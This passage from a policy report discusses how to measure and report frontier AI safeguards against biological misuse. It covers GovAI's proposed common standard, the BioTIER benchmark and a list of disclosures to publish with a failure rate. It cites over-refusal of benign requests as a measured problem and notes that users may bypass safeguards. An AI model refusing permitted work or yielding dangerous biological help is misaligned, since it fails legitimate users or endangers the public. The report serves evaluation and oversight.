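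Published figures do not fit directly into this formula, though. In the protocol trial, participants could question an unprotected model for 16 hours, whereas a safeguard failure in a refusal test is often a single answer. Suppose an attacker needs five different answers and has a 1% chance of getting each one on any attempt. After 100 independent attempts at each, the chance of having all five is only about 10%. The average harm per failure is also extremely uncertain, since most harmful answers would lead to no harm and a very few might contribute to a disaster. The formula is best for checking whether an improvement in safeguards is plausibly large enough to offset an increase in capability.

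Better grading would narrow the gap between the two measures. Marshall and colleagues plan to assess whether models' answers to dangerous requests are accurate and practical. Testers could then report how many failures would have given an attacker substantial help, and whether that number was falling along with the total.

### GovAI's proposal for a common standard

Developers currently choose their own tests, so even careful readers can rarely compare companies fairly. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes one consequence. When Anthropic released Fable to the public, some people feared users could get around its safeguards, and government officials had to improvise a response through informal channels.

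*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a June 2026 paper by Bhuvana Sudarshan and Luca Righetti for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), makes seven recommendations, most of which address a problem described above.

| | What developers should do | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report results on shared benchmarks, by type of biological risk, with the share of benign requests blocked | Different test sets, averages that hide gaps, and over-refusal |
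| 2 | Report in a standard way how easily users can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs when they do | Adaptive attackers and rising capability |
| 3 | Assess each major version of the product separately | Different safeguards for different customers |
| 4 | Specify how safeguards must strengthen as the model becomes more helpful within a capability tier | Rising capability |
| 5 | Report how they reassess and update safeguards after new findings | Results that go out of date |
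| 6 | Give vetted researchers access to more capable models through special programmes | Over-refusal |
| 7 | Add other oversight when they relax a model's restrictions for those researchers | Misuse by approved users |

The first three recommendations would let readers compare how the public versions of two products did on the same biological requests, instead of relying on one overall figure for each company. The second also adds capability to the comparison, because two models whose safeguards are equally easy to bypass may then offer very different help.

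The fourth recommendation deals with a weakness of broad capability thresholds. Anthropic has placed every recent top model between CB-1 and CB-2, although the models have become considerably more capable. If a developer had to improve its safeguards only when a model crossed a threshold, the risk could grow for several generations without triggering a new requirement. Anthropic has at least once added safeguards before a model crossed the next threshold, when it added biology classifiers to Fable 5 while judging the model to be below CB-2.

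GovAI also outlines "safeguard levels", which would combine results for refusals, filters, access rules and monitoring into one judgement about whether a product is adequately protected against a particular kind of attacker. A level that is adequate against a lone beginner might be inadequate against a well-funded team. A single judgement would be more useful to a regulator than a list of separate rates, but somebody would have to decide how to combine the results, and a good average could hide one layer that barely works. Sudarshan and Righetti call the framework preliminary and acknowledge that current tests mostly cover the model itself and miss much of the rest of the system. The report has had extensive feedback but no formal peer review.

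In an early response, Marshall and colleagues cited the proposal in July 2026 when they called for standard tests and reporting. They want developers to agree on a minimum definition of dangerous biological content. Their support is not entirely independent, because Righetti had already worked with one of BioTIER's senior authors on another reporting standard, and BioTIER is an obvious candidate for a shared benchmark.

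The most serious objection to uniform testing methods is that they can give every developer the same blind spot. In BioTIER, most of the 52 models answered every request on one dangerous topic, which gives some reason to worry about this. If all companies aimed at one benchmark that left out such a topic, their failure rates could fall together while their models still answered dangerous requests about it. Marshall and colleagues recommend varied attacks and regular revisions, but every revision makes it harder to compare new results with old. Running older models on each new edition would preserve the comparison, at some extra cost.

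In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum declined to recommend an ideal combination of safeguards based on effectiveness, because how to measure their resistance to new kinds of attack was still an open research question. Unlike GovAI's first three recommendations, a safeguard level that certifies a product as adequately protected also depends on an answer to that question.

Some companies already follow the last two recommendations in part. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all vet users for access to advanced capabilities and monitor account activity. Doing this reliably is hard because approved users can share their login details and, as Marshall and colleagues point out, it is much easier to check who somebody is than what they intend.

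### What developers should publish with a failure rate

A standard for reporting capability tests already covers much of what readers need. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests, after consulting 23 experts. The checklist includes the exact model version, the active safeguards, the number of questions and runs, the uncertainty, and how well automated graders agree with other graders. If a detail could help an attacker, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues recommend showing it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishing a statement from that body. Developers could handle sensitive safeguard results in the same way.

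For a safeguard failure rate to be comparable with an earlier one or with another company's, a developer should publish:

- the model version, the product, the test date and which safeguards were on
- the number of different harmful requests, the number of attempts at each, and the number of failures for each type of biological risk
- whether the rate counts failed attempts or requests that failed at least once, with its range of uncertainty
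- what counted as harmful help, who or what graded the replies, and how often specialists disagreed with the grades
- whether attackers could adapt, and how much skill and time they had
- the over-refusal rate in the same configuration
- the previous model's result on the same test
- the newest capability results for the model without its safeguards
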